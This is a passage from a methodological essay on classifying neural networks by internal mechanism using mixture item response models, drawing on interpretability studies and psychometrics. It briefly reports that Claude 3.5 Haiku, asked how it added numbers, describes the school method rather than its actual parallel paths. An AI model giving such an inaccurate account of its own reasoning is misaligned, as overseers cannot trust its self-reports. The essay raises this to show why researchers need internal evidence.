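| 2. Swap the last two | BCA | Even |
| 3. Swap the first two | CBA | Odd |
| 4. Move the first to the end | BAC | Odd |

The last column shows the *parity* of the order, meaning whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps to produce. Moving the first of three objects to the end takes two swaps, so move 4 leaves the parity unchanged.

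A network could go through the moves one at a time, as in the table, or it could use the *associative algorithm*, which combines neighbouring moves. Moves 1 and 2 together move the first letter to the end, and moves 3 and 4 together swap the last two. Combining these two results turns ABC into BCA and then BAC, the right answer. Each round doubles the number of moves in a group, so four moves need two rounds and 100 moves need seven. A transformer can carry out one round per layer.

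In the *parity-associative algorithm*, the network first counts the moves that change the parity. Their order doesn't matter, so the network can do this in a few layers however long the series is. The example has three such moves, so the final order must be odd, which leaves only BAC, ACB and CBA. The network then identifies the right one by combining moves in larger and larger groups. This second step seems to vary somewhat between networks, and Li, Guo and Andreas suspect that it relies partly on memorisation.

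### What the two algorithms predict inside a network

Li, Guo and Andreas derived signatures for these two algorithms and two others, one that goes through the moves step by step and one that finds the answer in a fixed number of layers. For the patching signature, they changed the first move of a series and ran the network on the result. They then restored the original activity at one layer, at every position from the start of the series up to a chosen point. They measured how far this moved the network back towards its original answer, using the normalised scale described earlier.

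If the network uses the associative algorithm, the stretch of positions that must be restored should double with each layer. At first, only position 1 has to be restored, because only the first move has changed. After one layer, the effect of that move has been combined into position 2, and after two layers, into position 4. Restoring a shorter stretch no longer helps, because the effect has already spread beyond it.

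A network that uses the parity-associative algorithm should show the same doubling if the changed move preserves parity. If the change alters the parity, the final position will already contain the wrong parity after the first few layers, so restoring earlier positions brings back only the other part of the answer. The network should then move partway towards its original answer and produce orders with the wrong parity. Li, Guo and Andreas found these errors in the networks that matched the rest of the signature. As with the predicted wrong sum in two-digit addition, this specific error is stronger evidence than a general loss of accuracy.

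Probing gives a simpler way to tell the two algorithms apart. Under both, a probe for the full order should succeed on longer and longer series in deeper layers, but a probe for parity should succeed in the early layers only if the network uses the shortcut. The parity probe did succeed in the early layers of the parity-associative networks. In the associative networks, a linear probe could read parity only at the last layer or not at all.

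Every network with the associative probing signature also had the associative patching signature, and the same held for the parity-associative signatures. The researchers found no evidence of the step-by-step algorithm or the one with a fixed number of layers. They also found attention heads that concentrated on parity-changing moves in the parity-associative networks, but none in the associative ones. This is good evidence for two kinds of mechanism, though Li, Guo and Andreas caution that while a network using one of these algorithms must show its signatures, a network using some other algorithm might show them too.

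### Classifying networks by their answers

The two kinds of network also fail differently as the series gets longer. Li, Guo and Andreas recorded the length at which accuracy first dropped below 98%, for both the full order and its parity. The two lengths were the same in associative networks, but in parity-associative networks the parity stayed accurate for longer, so at some lengths these networks got the order wrong and its parity right. Associative networks also tended to stay accurate on longer series than parity-associative networks did.

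The same difference appears early in training. Associative networks improve on order and parity together, whereas parity-associative networks first learn the parity over the whole series and only then the order. After establishing this, Li, Guo and Andreas classified each network in their later experiments by its accuracy at different lengths after 10,000 training steps, instead of waiting for the internal signatures.

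These later experiments tested what influences which mechanism a model learns, and found that model size made little difference. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the associative and parity-associative mechanisms. Pythia models mostly learned the associative mechanism if they had already been trained to predict text, and the parity-associative one if they had not.

Li, Guo and Andreas could also influence which strategy a network learned. They first trained some networks to predict artificial documents made of the six possible moves, with each document favouring certain moves. Networks that started from random weights and received this training always became associative. First training networks to report only the parity made them parity-associative, including the Pythia models that would otherwise have become associative. Training on completely random documents had no effect, so extra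 training alone did not explain these results.

Classifying the networks by their answers is reasonable here because the researchers had first tied the answers to internal evidence. But that connection might not hold when the training changes, just as the connection between mechanism and results on long lists did not hold when the sorting networks got a second head. Checking the internal signatures of a sample of the steered networks would show whether their answers still matched their mechanisms.

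These labels also cannot replace internal evidence when testing a mixture model, because they come from the networks' answers, as the response classes do. Only networks with patching or probing results could be used to compare the response classes with internal mechanisms.

### Shuffles that separate the networks

A mixture model cannot separate the groups using only short series, because every network orders those correctly. The test must include series long enough for the networks to make mistakes, and the researcher must record the parity of each answer. Scoring only whether the full order is right would mainly show that associative networks stay accurate on longer series, which again looks like greater ability. Scoring parity as well shows that the groups differ in which tasks they find difficult. Associative networks begin to struggle with parity and order at the same length, while parity-associative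 networks still find parity easy at some lengths where order is hard.

The two scores should come from different series, because an answer with the right order automatically has the right parity. If both came from the same series, a mixture model that treated them as independent could produce a spurious class.

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, studied what networks answer when they can no longer track the exact order of objects. They trained small transformers from random weights on many kinds of moves, including shuffles of three, four and five objects. On long series of moves, the networks gave the right order of three objects about 33% of the time and of five objects about 1.7% of the time, the rates expected from picking at random among the 3 or 60 orders with the correct parity. With four objects, over 99.7% of the answers had the right parity. Rearranging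 the moves in a long series hardly changed the networks' predictions, as expected if the networks were only counting parity changes.

These rates show how much a test loses by ignoring which wrong answers a network gives. In a constructed example, the series are so long that a parity-associative network knows only the parity and an associative network knows nothing. With three objects, the first network gets the order right 1/3 of the time and the second 1/6 of the time. The formula for the average evidence from an item then gives about 0.08 nats per item when the order is scored right or wrong, so reaching odds of 100 to 1 takes about 56 items. With five objects, the chances fall to 1/60 and 1/120, and the same odds take about 1,400 items. If the researcher scores parity instead, the chances are 1 and 1/2 with either number of objects, and seven items are enough.

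Scoring only the parity can misclassify a network. One of Zhang and Li's networks, trained in a different way on four objects, tracked more than the parity. It could tell apart six groups of four orders each, and guessed within the right group. A test that scored only parity would put this network in the parity class, so it is better to save the whole answer and decide on the groupings beforehand.

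It may also be wrong to assume that series of different lengths test the same mechanism. Results on shuffles of five objects in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) suggest that transformers learn largely separate solutions for each length. If so, a network's errors on 150 moves may reveal little about how it handled 50. A researcher would have to repeat the patching at the lengths used in the test, including those at which the networks begin to fail.

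## Networks that use several strategies at once

A mixture item response model places each test taker in one class for the whole test. This suits the sorting networks, since each either needed its second attention layer or didn't. But a network can combine several methods on one item or switch methods between items, and language models trained on ordinary text often seem to do both.

The standard model can assign a network to one strategy with near certainty even when the network switches between two. With the earlier strategies A and B, users of A solve one kind of item 90% of the time and the other kind 30% of the time, and users of B do the reverse. Suppose a network uses A on a random 60% of the items and B on the rest. On average, it will solve 66% of the first kind and 54% of the second, a difference of six items on a test with 50 of each kind. Each additional success on the first kind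 multiplies the odds in favour of class A by 21, so six give odds of about 86 million to 1, although the network uses B on about 40 of the 100 items.

The result would vary by chance. For about 82% of such networks, the odds would favour A by at least 100 to 1, and for about 6% they would favour B by at least as much. A longer test would increase the model's confidence but not its accuracy about what the network does.

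### A bag of heuristics

Arithmetic is the best-studied case of a network combining methods on one item. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how four language models add, subtract, multiply and divide whole numbers. These models read a number such as 226 as a single token, which makes the digit-by-digit school method harder to use. The answer forms in the later layers, in the parts that process each token separately. Each neuron in those parts has an activity level that depends on the input and raises or lowers the logits of certain tokens. About 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5% of the layer's total, were enough to reproduce most of the arithmetic.

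One neuron in the 24th layer of Llama3-8B is highly active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and when active it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. On 226 − 68 it therefore raises the logit of 158, but also those of 157 and 171, so the network needs other neurons to single out the answer. As a hypothetical example, suppose a second neuron raises the logits of numbers from 120 to 160 and a third raises those of numbers ending in 8. Two of the three neurons would raise the logits of many numbers, but all three would raise only that of 158.

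Nikankin and colleagues call each rule a heuristic and the collection a "bag of heuristics". Some rules concern only one of the two numbers, such as whether the first is even, and pass information to later layers instead of favouring particular answers. For each operation, the researchers matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons to at least one rule. That figure depends on rules they chose after looking at the neurons, and they counted a neuron as a match if its preferred problems overlapped with the rule's by more than 60%.

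Two ablation experiments give stronger evidence. In the first, Nikankin and colleagues disabled all the neurons for one rule and tested the network on problems that did and didn't meet the rule's condition. On problems that met the condition, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. It fell less on the others. The network still solved most of the problems that met the condition, partly because other rules also supported the right answer.

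In the second experiment, for each problem, the researchers disabled neurons whose rules should apply to it. This reduced accuracy far more than disabling the same number of neurons with irrelevant rules. In Pythia-6.9B, disabling 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined. The components that matter therefore change from problem to problem within one network.

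The rules might also explain why a network fails on particular items. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B solved with 50 that it missed. The missed problems had more relevant neurons on average, so a shortage of rules was not the cause. But the neurons' combined support for the right answer was slightly weaker on those problems. The difference was slight and the sample was only 100 problems, so this is only suggestive. If this explanation is right, two networks with the same general method could find different items hard because their neurons' contributions add up differently. A mixture model might then put the networks in different classes, although one could reasonably call the whole set of rules a single strategy.

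### Symbols, words and code

If a network used different neurons for 7 × 8 and for a word problem with the same numbers, a researcher would have to treat the two formats as different tasks. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested whether three Llama models use the same neurons across formats. They identified the most important neurons separately for symbols, word problems and Python code, then kept those shared by all three. For addition and subtraction, 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer reproduced nearly all of the models' performance, as long as attention and the earlier layers stayed intact.

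They then looked for problems that a model solved in one format but missed in another. They copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one, which repaired over 97% of failed additions and subtractions and 80% to 85% of failed multiplications. Copying the activity of the same number of random neurons repaired almost none.

Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures came from the state of a common circuit rather than from separate circuits. The repairs are weaker evidence for this than their success rate makes them seem. The neurons already supported the right answer in the successful run, so copying their activity could repair a failure whatever had caused it, including a misread word problem. The result does show that the same neurons can deliver the answer in every format. However, only 30.6% of the shared neurons matched exactly the same set of rules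 in all three formats, although the sets usually overlapped.

Sharing these neurons doesn't make the formats equally hard. The models' accuracy on up to 2,520 multiplications was as follows:

| Model | Symbols | Code | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 21.0% | 73.3% | 48.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.0% | 90.3% | 49.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.4% | 96.9% | 65.3% |

The smallest model does better with words than with symbols, while the other two do better with symbols. On the Rasch scale, symbols are about 1.25 units harder than words for the smallest model and 0.66 units easier for the middle one. Given many networks of each kind, a mixture model could easily split them into two classes based on such answers. The classes might then reflect how well the networks read each format rather than how they multiply, much like the classes of pupils who knew farming or sailing words.

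### Adding with circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe the same kind of arithmetic very differently. They studied sums of numbers from 0 to 99 in three language models. Nikankin and colleagues had also studied two of these, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. The models represent a number by its position on a straight line and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. Together, the line and circles form a kind of helix.

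Adding two numbers then means adding their angles on each circle, as on the twelve-hour clock earlier. For 27 + 35, the circle that repeats every 10 gives 72°, the position of every number ending in 2. The circle that repeats every 100 gives 223.2°, the position of both 62 and 162. The straight line can distinguish 62 from 162 because it represents size.

To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark used activation patching: they ran a model on one sum and inserted the activity for a number from another sum. Inserting the full activity raised the logit of the other sum's answer by 8.3 at the most effective layer. Inserting only the part that the helix formula describes raised it by 7.2, so the formula captures most of what the model uses. In GPT-J, some attention heads bring the two numbers together at the last token, layers 14 to 18 build the helix for their sum, and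 later layers convert it into an answer.

Kantamneni and Tegmark identify this method with the Clock algorithm, but they couldn't isolate the step that combines the two numbers, which is where Clock and Pizza differ. A circular representation of the sum could come from either algorithm or from something else. They also say the Clock algorithm may be only one of several methods the models use together.

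Much of the disagreement with the bag-of-heuristics account may be about the level of description. A neuron that prefers sums ending in 2 follows a heuristic, but it also responds to a position on a circle that repeats every 10. Among the neurons Naganna and colleagues found to be shared for addition, the most common rules concerned the result's digit patterns and its remainder after division, and such rules tend to repeat at regular intervals. Nikankin and colleagues accept that circular features matter but consider them only part of the mechanism, since other neurons respond to ranges of numbers. A researcher could therefore have good evidence for labeling GPT-J either "trigonometric" or "heuristic", and the labels would not distinguish two groups of networks.

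### Parallel paths and a wrong explanation

Anthropic researchers traced addition in the company's own model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and found separate paths working in parallel (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). One path estimates the rough size of the sum, while another determines its last digit using something like a lookup table. For 36 + 59, an entry for numbers ending in 6 and 9 supports answers ending in 5. If the first path narrows the sum to ten consecutive numbers, say 88 to 97, only 95 fits both.

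When a user asks the model how it added the numbers, it describes the method taught in school. It may have learned that description from people's explanations of addition, separately from learning to add. So researchers cannot classify networks by asking them for their method, just as psychologists cannot rely on people's verbal reports alone.

Errors from parallel paths could also cause a mixture model to misclassify a network. If the rough estimate in the example were about ten too low, the network would answer 85. A network that ignores carries gives the same answer, because 6 + 9 leaves a 5 and 3 + 5 makes 8. A mixture model that forms classes from wrong answers could place both networks in a "no carry" class, although the first has no carrying step to omit. An answer of 105, which is ten too high, would count against that interpretation, so it would help to have many such errors rather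 than one.

### Different circuits for different items

In these arithmetic studies, the networks combine methods on each problem. A network may also use one mechanism for some test items and another for the rest. The usual circuit search would miss this because it averages each connection's importance over all the items and returns a single circuit.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, demonstrated the problem by deliberately mixing two tasks: addition, and a task in which the model reads which object is in which box and then names the object in a particular box. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the circuit for addition had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on the boxes. (A negative value means the circuit did worse than the fully ablated network.) The circuit for the boxes scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition.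 A circuit found on an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes.

The search had largely joined two circuits together, so those last two figures don't show that the model uses one mechanism for both tasks. Of the mixed circuit's connections, 15% appeared only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the box circuit. High faithfulness on a whole test therefore doesn't justify assigning a network to one strategy for that test.

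Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote variants of four tasks, changing features such as the number of people in a sentence, its grammar or the position of the object in the list. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if it was less faithful on another variant than that variant's own circuit, by more than chance would explain.

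| Task | Both ways | One way | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming who received something (the John and Mary sentences) | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Naming the object in a box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total of 136 pairs, over three models | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The 7 pairs in which neither circuit transferred are the best evidence of different mechanisms. Transfer in only one direction is much harder to interpret. In one case, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for two, but a circuit for adding two didn't work for three. The longer sum may need everything the shorter one needs, plus something more. So the 93 pairs where some transfer failed may not all involve a change of strategy.

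The box task also suggests that mechanisms can shift gradually. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for retrieving the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that position but only 0.27 on the eighth. Circuits for neighbouring positions shared more connections and transferred better than circuits for distant ones, so there may be no natural boundary between one mechanism and the next.

Rai and colleagues propose grouping the items before looking for circuits. They record which connections matter for each item and cluster items with similar records, much as a mixture model groups test takers with similar answers. For the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, between 87% and 100% of the items fell into a cluster dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random groups. For the other pairs, circuits found from the clusters were not consistently more distinct than circuits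 from random groups. The method can suggest where a network changes mechanism, but a researcher would still have to test the circuits to confirm this.

A model can even vary its approach to the same item. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, collected correct solutions to 469 mathematics problems that allow at least three approaches. Qwen2.5-7B used about two approaches on average across sixteen solutions for each problem. Another language model labelled which solutions shared an approach, and its labels matched human labels on 85% of a sample of pairs. The labels describe the written solutions, which may differ from the computation behind them, but they make it doubtful that a model has only one strategy even for a single problem.

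### Blended predictions

Sometimes a network's answer lies between the answers of two strategies, as if it had averaged them. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) reports this for in-context learning, where a network picks up a pattern from its prompt without any change to its weights. In one of the paper's tasks, small transformers predicted the colour of the next ball drawn from an urn, given the colours of the balls drawn before it. During training, the balls came from a fixed collection of urns.

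The two sensible ways to predict are memorising and generalising. A memorising predictor works out which of the training urns the balls probably came from. A generalising predictor allows for any possible urn and relies mostly on counting the colours.

Suppose a network was trained on two urns, one with 90% red balls and one with 10%, and has now seen three red balls and one blue. The mostly red urn is 81 times as likely to produce these draws, so the memorising predictor gives red a probability of about 0.89. The generalising predictor adds one imaginary ball of each colour to the counts and gives (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or about 0.67. If the network gives the first prediction a weight of 0.25 and the second 0.75, its prediction is about 0.72.

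Wurgaft and colleagues describe a network's prediction in this way:

prediction = w · memorising + (1 − w) · generalising, where w = 1/(1 + exp(−η)) and η = γN^(1−α)ΔL − ΔK.

N is the amount of training, ΔL is how much better the memorising predictor fits the training data, and ΔK is a penalty for its greater complexity. The constants γ and α set how quickly the weight given to the better fit grows with training. Early in training, the penalty outweighs the better fit and the network mostly generalises. Later, the better fit can outweigh the penalty, and the network shifts towards memorising. More training urns delay this shift by making memorising more complex.

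They fitted only three constants, γ, α and one that scales the penalty, to networks from 11 training runs. The formula then predicted the networks' outputs very well, including for training conditions they had not used in the fit. In a similar task with linear equations, it explained 97% of the variation on average over many settings. The weight changes quickly around the point where the two predictors are equally favoured, so a sample of networks trained under very different conditions might fall largely into two groups, with a few blends in between.

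Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the formula using only the networks' outputs. A network might compute both predictions and average them, or reach the same number by a single method. In the constructed example, a generalising predictor that starts with a quarter of a ball of each colour, instead of a whole one, would also give 0.72. A longer series distinguishes the two explanations. After 36 red balls and 24 blue, the blend gives about 0.67 and the altered generalising predictor about 0.60. A researcher would still need to find the components of both predictors and intervene on them to establish that a network contains both.

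### Reading the strategy from hidden states

If a network changes strategy between items, it would help to detect which strategy it uses on each item. In *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, Altabaa and Lafferty (2026) trained language models on worked solutions to artificial problems such as sorting, adding and finding a path through a grid. Each solution followed one of several known procedures. Linear probes could often identify the procedure from the model's hidden states (its internal activity at each token), especially where the procedures required different steps.

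This result is useful, but a model partway through a solution has already written some of it, and a probe may detect the procedure from those earlier steps. Detecting the strategy before the model has written anything would be more impressive.

Altabaa and Lafferty also trained a version of each model that first chooses a hidden code for the problem and then writes a solution using that code. They wanted different codes to produce different strategies. With standard training, the model did not use the code, because it could already produce the same mixture of solutions without it. The codes matched the strategies only after the researchers gave more weight to tokens that were hard for the original model to predict, where a solution is more likely to branch. Even then, the same code could correspond to different strategies in different tasks, which a single set of classes for the whole test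 would have missed.

### Models that allow for several strategies

The simplest extension of a mixture model lets a test taker belong to a different class on each type of item. The model could then describe a network that uses strategy A for short sums and B for long ones. This would suit the variants whose circuits did not transfer to one another. The researcher has to define the item types in advance. Each type also needs its own items that distinguish the strategies, so a test with four types needs about four times as many of them. The number of possible combinations grows quickly too, since two strategies on four item types allow 16.

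A partial-membership model instead gives each test taker a weight for every strategy. With two strategies, the chance of solving item i is

P(correct) = g · Pᵢ(A) + (1 − g) · Pᵢ(B),

where g is the weight on A. This has the same form as the formula for blended predictions. It also differs from a class probability, which expresses the analyst's uncertainty about a test taker who is assumed to use one strategy throughout. In the example at the start of this section, the network's success rates on the two kinds of item differed by 12 percentage points. They would differ by 60 points if it always used A and by −60 if it always used B, which puts g at 0.6. After 100 items the standard error is about 0.08, so the estimate is rough, but it is far closer to the truth than odds of 86 million to 1.

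Where mechanisms differ by degree, as they seem to across list positions and in the coin task described earlier, continuous dimensions may fit better than classes. A model with two dimensions could be

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(aᵢ₁θ₁ + aᵢ₂θ₂ − bᵢ))),

where θ₁ and θ₂ are a network's strengths in two mechanisms and aᵢ₁ and aᵢ₂ are how much item i draws on each. Strength in one can make up for weakness in the other, which is reasonable for heuristics that add their support for an answer. It is less reasonable for the parallel paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where both the rough size and the last digit have to be right. If those paths succeeded independently 95% and 90% of the time, the network would be right about 86% of the time, and improving one path could never raise that above the accuracy of the other.

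Under the partial-membership formula, a network with g = 0.6 might switch between strategies, using A on 60% of the items and B on the rest, or it might blend the two on every item. Right-or-wrong scores look the same in both cases, but the probabilities that the network gives to the right answer should differ. On items where that probability is 0.9 under A and 0.3 under B, a switching network should give about 0.9 on some items and 0.3 on others, while a blending network should give about 0.66 on all of them. Ablating the components for A would be a further test. It should affect a switching network only on the items where it uses A, but it should shift a blending network's probabilities on every item where the two strategies differ.

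## Comparing the response classes with the mechanisms

Even when each network uses one strategy throughout, any count of matches between the response classes and the mechanisms depends on how the researcher formed the groups. A mismatch can also have several causes, including mistakes about the mechanisms.

### Fitting the classes without seeing the mechanisms

Different people should fit the mixture model and identify the networks' mechanisms, and neither should know the other's results. Fitting a mixture involves many defensible choices, such as which items to drop and how many classes to keep. Someone who knew the mechanisms might unintentionally favour choices that make the classes match them.

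The fitting algorithm starts from random values and adjusts them until no small change improves the fit, so it may stop at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. *Differential Item Functioning* recommends running it from many starting points and checking that the class sizes, item difficulties and class probabilities are stable. Two runs can also reach the same solution with classes 1 and 2 swapped, because the numbering is arbitrary.

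To choose the number of classes, the researcher fits models with one class, then two, then three, and usually keeps the one with the best BIC. The number of known mechanisms should not affect this choice. The usual significance test for adding parameters doesn't work here, because if the extra class is empty, its item difficulties could take any value. The researcher can instead generate several hundred artificial data sets from the fitted one-class model and count how often the two-class model has the better BIC. If it does in 30% of them, finding a second class in the real data is weak evidence that one exists.

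The researcher then has to decide which class corresponds to which mechanism. Trying every pairing and keeping the best one inflates the agreement. With two classes, it could never fall below 50%. Predictions written down beforehand are a better basis for the pairing. In the task of finding the smallest number, for example, the gap in difficulty between lists with duplicates and crowded lists should be larger for single-stage networks than for two-stage ones.

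Such a prediction has to compare items, because the difference in a single item's difficulty between two classes depends on what is assumed about their abilities. *Differential Item Functioning* gives an example with five items. Three are equally hard for two groups, and the last two are easier for the second group, by 0.6 and 0.8 on the Rasch scale. If the analyst wrongly assumes that the last item is equally hard for both, the second group's average ability comes out 0.8 higher, and the other four items seem harder for that group, by 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2. Both descriptions fit the answers equally well, so the analyst can't tell from the data which is right. But in both, the last item is easier relative to the fourth for the second group than for the first, by 0.2.

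### A worked comparison

In this constructed example, 26 of 100 networks use mechanism A and 74 use mechanism B, the same split that Gatmiry and colleagues found among sorting networks in one condition. The mixture model produced two classes, and the written predictions pair class 1 with mechanism A.

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism A | 24 | 2 | 26 |
| Mechanism B | 5 | 69 | 74 |
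| Total | 29 | 71 | 100 |

The groupings agree on 24 + 69 = 93 of the 100 networks. This figure overstates how well the mixture model distinguishes the mechanisms, because putting all 100 networks in class 2 would already give 74% agreement.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that group sizes alone would produce. If class had nothing to do with mechanism, 29% of the 26 A networks would fall into class 1 and 71% of the 74 B networks into class 2. That makes about 60 agreements, so

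κ = (0.93 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) ≈ 0.82,

where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. With 100 independent networks, the 95% interval runs from about 0.70 to 0.95.

The correction matters more when one mechanism is rare. Suppose 5 of the 100 networks used mechanism A, and the mixture model put two of those five in class 1 along with four B networks. Agreement would still be 93%, but kappa would be 0.33, and three of the five A networks would be in the wrong class.

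Kappa requires a pairing of classes with mechanisms. The adjusted Rand index does not, because it counts pairs of networks. In the main example there are 4,950 pairs, and 2,633 of them share both a mechanism and a class. Chance would produce about 1,767 such pairs. The index takes as its maximum the average of the 3,026 pairs that share a mechanism and the 2,891 that share a class, which is 2,958.5. The result is

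(2,633 − 1,767) / (2,958.5 − 1,767) ≈ 0.73.

It also works when the mixture model finds three classes and there are only two mechanisms.

All these figures are calculated by assigning each network entirely to its more probable class. To check whether the class probabilities are calibrated, the researcher can average the larger of each network's two probabilities. If the average is 0.93, about seven of the 100 networks should be in the wrong class, which matches the actual number. If it is 0.99, only about one should be, so the probabilities are too close to 0 and 1. With more networks, the researcher can check each probability level separately. For example, about 80% of the networks with a class 1 probability near 0.8 should use mechanism A.

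### Checking the seven disagreements

To help explain the seven mismatches, the researcher can give all the networks a type of separating item that was not used to fit the classes. If the five B networks in class 1 answer these items like other B networks, they were probably put in class 1 by chance because the original test was short. If they keep answering like A networks, either the researcher misidentified their mechanism or mechanism B can sometimes produce A's pattern of answers.

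The researcher should also re-examine the internal evidence for those seven networks and some of the others, because correcting labels only where the groupings disagree can raise the agreement but never lower it. It would be fairer to mix the seven with a random sample of the other 93 and give the evidence to someone who doesn't know which are which.

The last step is to change a mechanism and repeat the test. For example, in a network that adds by full carry, the researcher could ablate the component that passes on a carry caused by another carry. The network should now answer 502 to 357 + 245, as one-step carry predicts. If the researcher keeps the fitted item difficulties and recalculates the class probability, the network should move from the full-carry class to the one-step class. Ablating a similar component that is not involved in carrying should not have this effect. If both ablations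 move the network to the same class, that class may just be a group of networks that perform badly.

### Four possible results

*A Regularised Latent-Class Item Response Model for Detecting Measurement Non-Invariance* (Wallin and Huang, 2026) treats latent classes as groups of similar responses whose meaning needs outside evidence. A network's internal mechanisms can provide that evidence, and comparing them with the classes has four main possible outcomes. The counts below are hypothetical, with 100 networks in each row.

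| Result | Mechanism A (class 1, class 2) | Mechanism B (class 1, class 2) | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes match mechanisms | 24, 2 | 5, 69 | 0.73 |
| Classes without a mechanism | 40, 60 | None | 0 |
| Mechanisms without classes | 26, 0 | 74, 0 | 0 |
| Classes cut across mechanisms | 13, 13 | 37, 37 | −0.01 |

Three very different failures all give an index of about zero, so a researcher should always publish the full table of counts.

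### When the classes match the mechanisms

The response classes may match the mechanisms well only because one mechanism is more accurate than the other, as in sorting. The mixture model would then have separated weak networks from strong ones without detecting any difference in which items are hard for each group.

Comparing networks with the same total score tests whether accuracy alone explains the match between class and mechanism, because under the Rasch model, ability cannot explain why such networks solve different items. If class is still associated with mechanism among these networks, accuracy alone does not explain the match. If no A network has the same total score as any B network, the researcher needs new items on which the weaker mechanism does better.

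A shared cause, such as the initial weights used to steer some networks towards mechanism A, could also produce the match. Ablation helps test this because it changes a network's mechanism but not its training history. If the change also moves the network to the predicted class, the training history is a less likely explanation for the match.

### Classes without a mechanism

When a mixture model divides networks that all seem to use one mechanism, the classes may be spurious. An unusual distribution of ability is one possible source. Suppose the classes have identical item difficulties and differ only in their ability distributions fₖ. The formula for the mixture then simplifies to

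P(x) = Σₖ πₖ ∫ P(x | θ) fₖ(θ) dθ = ∫ P(x | θ) f(θ) dθ, with f(θ) = Σₖ πₖ fₖ(θ).

The right-hand side describes a single class whose ability distribution is f. If f is skewed or has two peaks, an analyst who assumes a bell curve within each class may need two classes to describe it. *Class enumeration false positive in skew-t family of continuous growth mixture models* points out the same ambiguity in mixtures of growth curves. Researchers use these mixtures both to find real subgroups and to approximate oddly shaped distributions, and they choose the number of classes with the same statistics for both purposes.

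Frick, Strobl and Zeileis (2014), in *Rasch Mixture Models for DIF Detection*, simulated how often this happens. Each of their data sets had 500 test takers and 20 items, and each item had the same difficulty for everyone. The test takers came from a weaker and a stronger group, so the total scores had two peaks when the groups were far apart in ability. Frick and colleagues fitted mixture models with one to three classes and used the BIC to choose the number of classes.

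To fit such a mixture, the analyst must specify how total scores are distributed within each class. A common version describes each distribution by its mean and spread, and can represent only a single peak or a U shape. As the gap between the ability groups grew, fitting this version produced more than one class in up to 53% of the data sets. Another version gives all classes the same distribution of total scores, so only the pattern of answers for a given total can separate them. Fitting it produced more than one class in at most 0.2% of the data sets.

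Trained networks may be especially prone to this problem because their accuracies can fall into high and low clusters, as Zhao and colleagues found for long sums. If the classes disappear when the model is refitted with the second version, the first fit was probably describing ability. Another option is to use a more flexible ability distribution. Hohmann, Holtmann and Eid (2018), in *Skew t Mixture Latent State-Trait Analysis*, allow skewed distributions within classes in a model for repeated measurements, and suggest that this may reduce the risk of spurious classes.

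Spurious classes can also come from local dependence, where answers to some items are more strongly correlated than ability explains. Jin and Jeon (2018), in *A Doubly Latent Space Joint Model for Local Item and Person Dependence*, give two examples: questions about the same reading passage, and timed tests, where people who run out of time miss all the remaining items. Similarly, a network whose output is cut off at a length limit would miss every item with a long answer.

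This can create a class even when all the networks are equally able. Suppose each network has an even chance of solving any of four items, but items 1 and 2 are rewordings of each other, so a network gets both right or both wrong. A mixture reproduces these answers exactly with two equal-sized classes, one that always solves items 1 and 2 and one that never does. The one-class Rasch model cannot, because it would have to make items 3 and 4 correlate as well. A researcher can test for this by keeping one item from each set of related items and fitting the mixture again.

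The third source is a wrong item curve. The Rasch model assumes that the chance of success rises with ability at the same rate for every item. Suppose one item is three times as steep as the others, and a person of ability 0 solves it half the time. A person of ability 1 then solves it 95% of the time, and a person of ability −1 solves it 5% of the time. Under the Rasch model, the item would need a difficulty of −2 for the first person and 2 for the second, so it looks four units easier for the stronger person. A mixture can fit this pattern with a strong class and a weak class.

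In *Spurious Latent Classes in the Mixture Rasch Model*, Alexeev, Templin and Cohen generated answers from a single class in which items differed in steepness, and the mixture Rasch model needed more than one class to fit them. *Robustness of Mixture IRT Models to Violations of Latent Normality* (Sen, 2014) reports that one steep item was enough to cause this.

Long tasks may produce steep items. If a network has to get 31 independent steps right to sort a list, raising its accuracy per step from 89% to 99% raises its chance of sorting the whole list from about 3% to 73%. On the Rasch scale, the chance of sorting the list rises almost twice as much as the chance of getting a single step right. A test that mixes long and short lists could therefore produce a second class even if all the networks worked the same way.

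The obvious remedy is a mixture model that gives each item its own steepness. Such models also performed better with unusual ability distributions in Sen's simulations, where the mixture Rasch model found spurious classes when ability had two peaks or was spread evenly. However, they have more parameters to estimate, which is a disadvantage with only 100 networks.

If the classes survive these refits, the internal labels may be wrong or too coarse. For example, a minority of the two-stage sorting networks needed their second attention layer even for the smallest gaps, and Gatmiry and colleagues take this as a sign that the two-stage group contains several valid solutions. If a mixture model divided the two-stage networks, it would be premature to call the classes spurious before checking whether they matched this difference.

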